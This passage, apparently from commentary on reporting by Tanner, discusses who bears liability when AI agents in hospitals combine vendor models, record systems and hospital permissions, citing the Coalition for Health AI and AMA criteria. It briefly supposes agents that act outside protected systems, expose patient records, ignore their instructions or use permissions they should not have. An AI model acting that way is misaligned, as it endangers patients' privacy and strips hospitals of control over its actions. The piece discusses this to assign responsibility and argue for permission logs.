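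The problem is harder in hospitals because an agent there may combine an AI company's model with another vendor's record system and the hospital's own permissions. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that health systems are "deeply concerned" about using agents for high-risk tasks. They fear that an agent could act outside the hospital's protected systems and expose patients' records, and that clinicians may not know why it made a particular decision. He also said Utah was considering shared liability.

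Tanner quotes nobody from the AI companies. The companies could plausibly reply that they sell a general-purpose model, and that the hospital decides which records the model can open and which orders it can place. The hospital could answer that it can't inspect the model or prevent the company from changing it. Both would be right, so their dispute is about control as well as payment. Under the AMA's criteria, the company would be responsible for an agent that ignored its instructions, and the hospital for one that used permissions it should never have had. Telling these cases apart after an injury would require a log of the agent's permissions as well as its actions.
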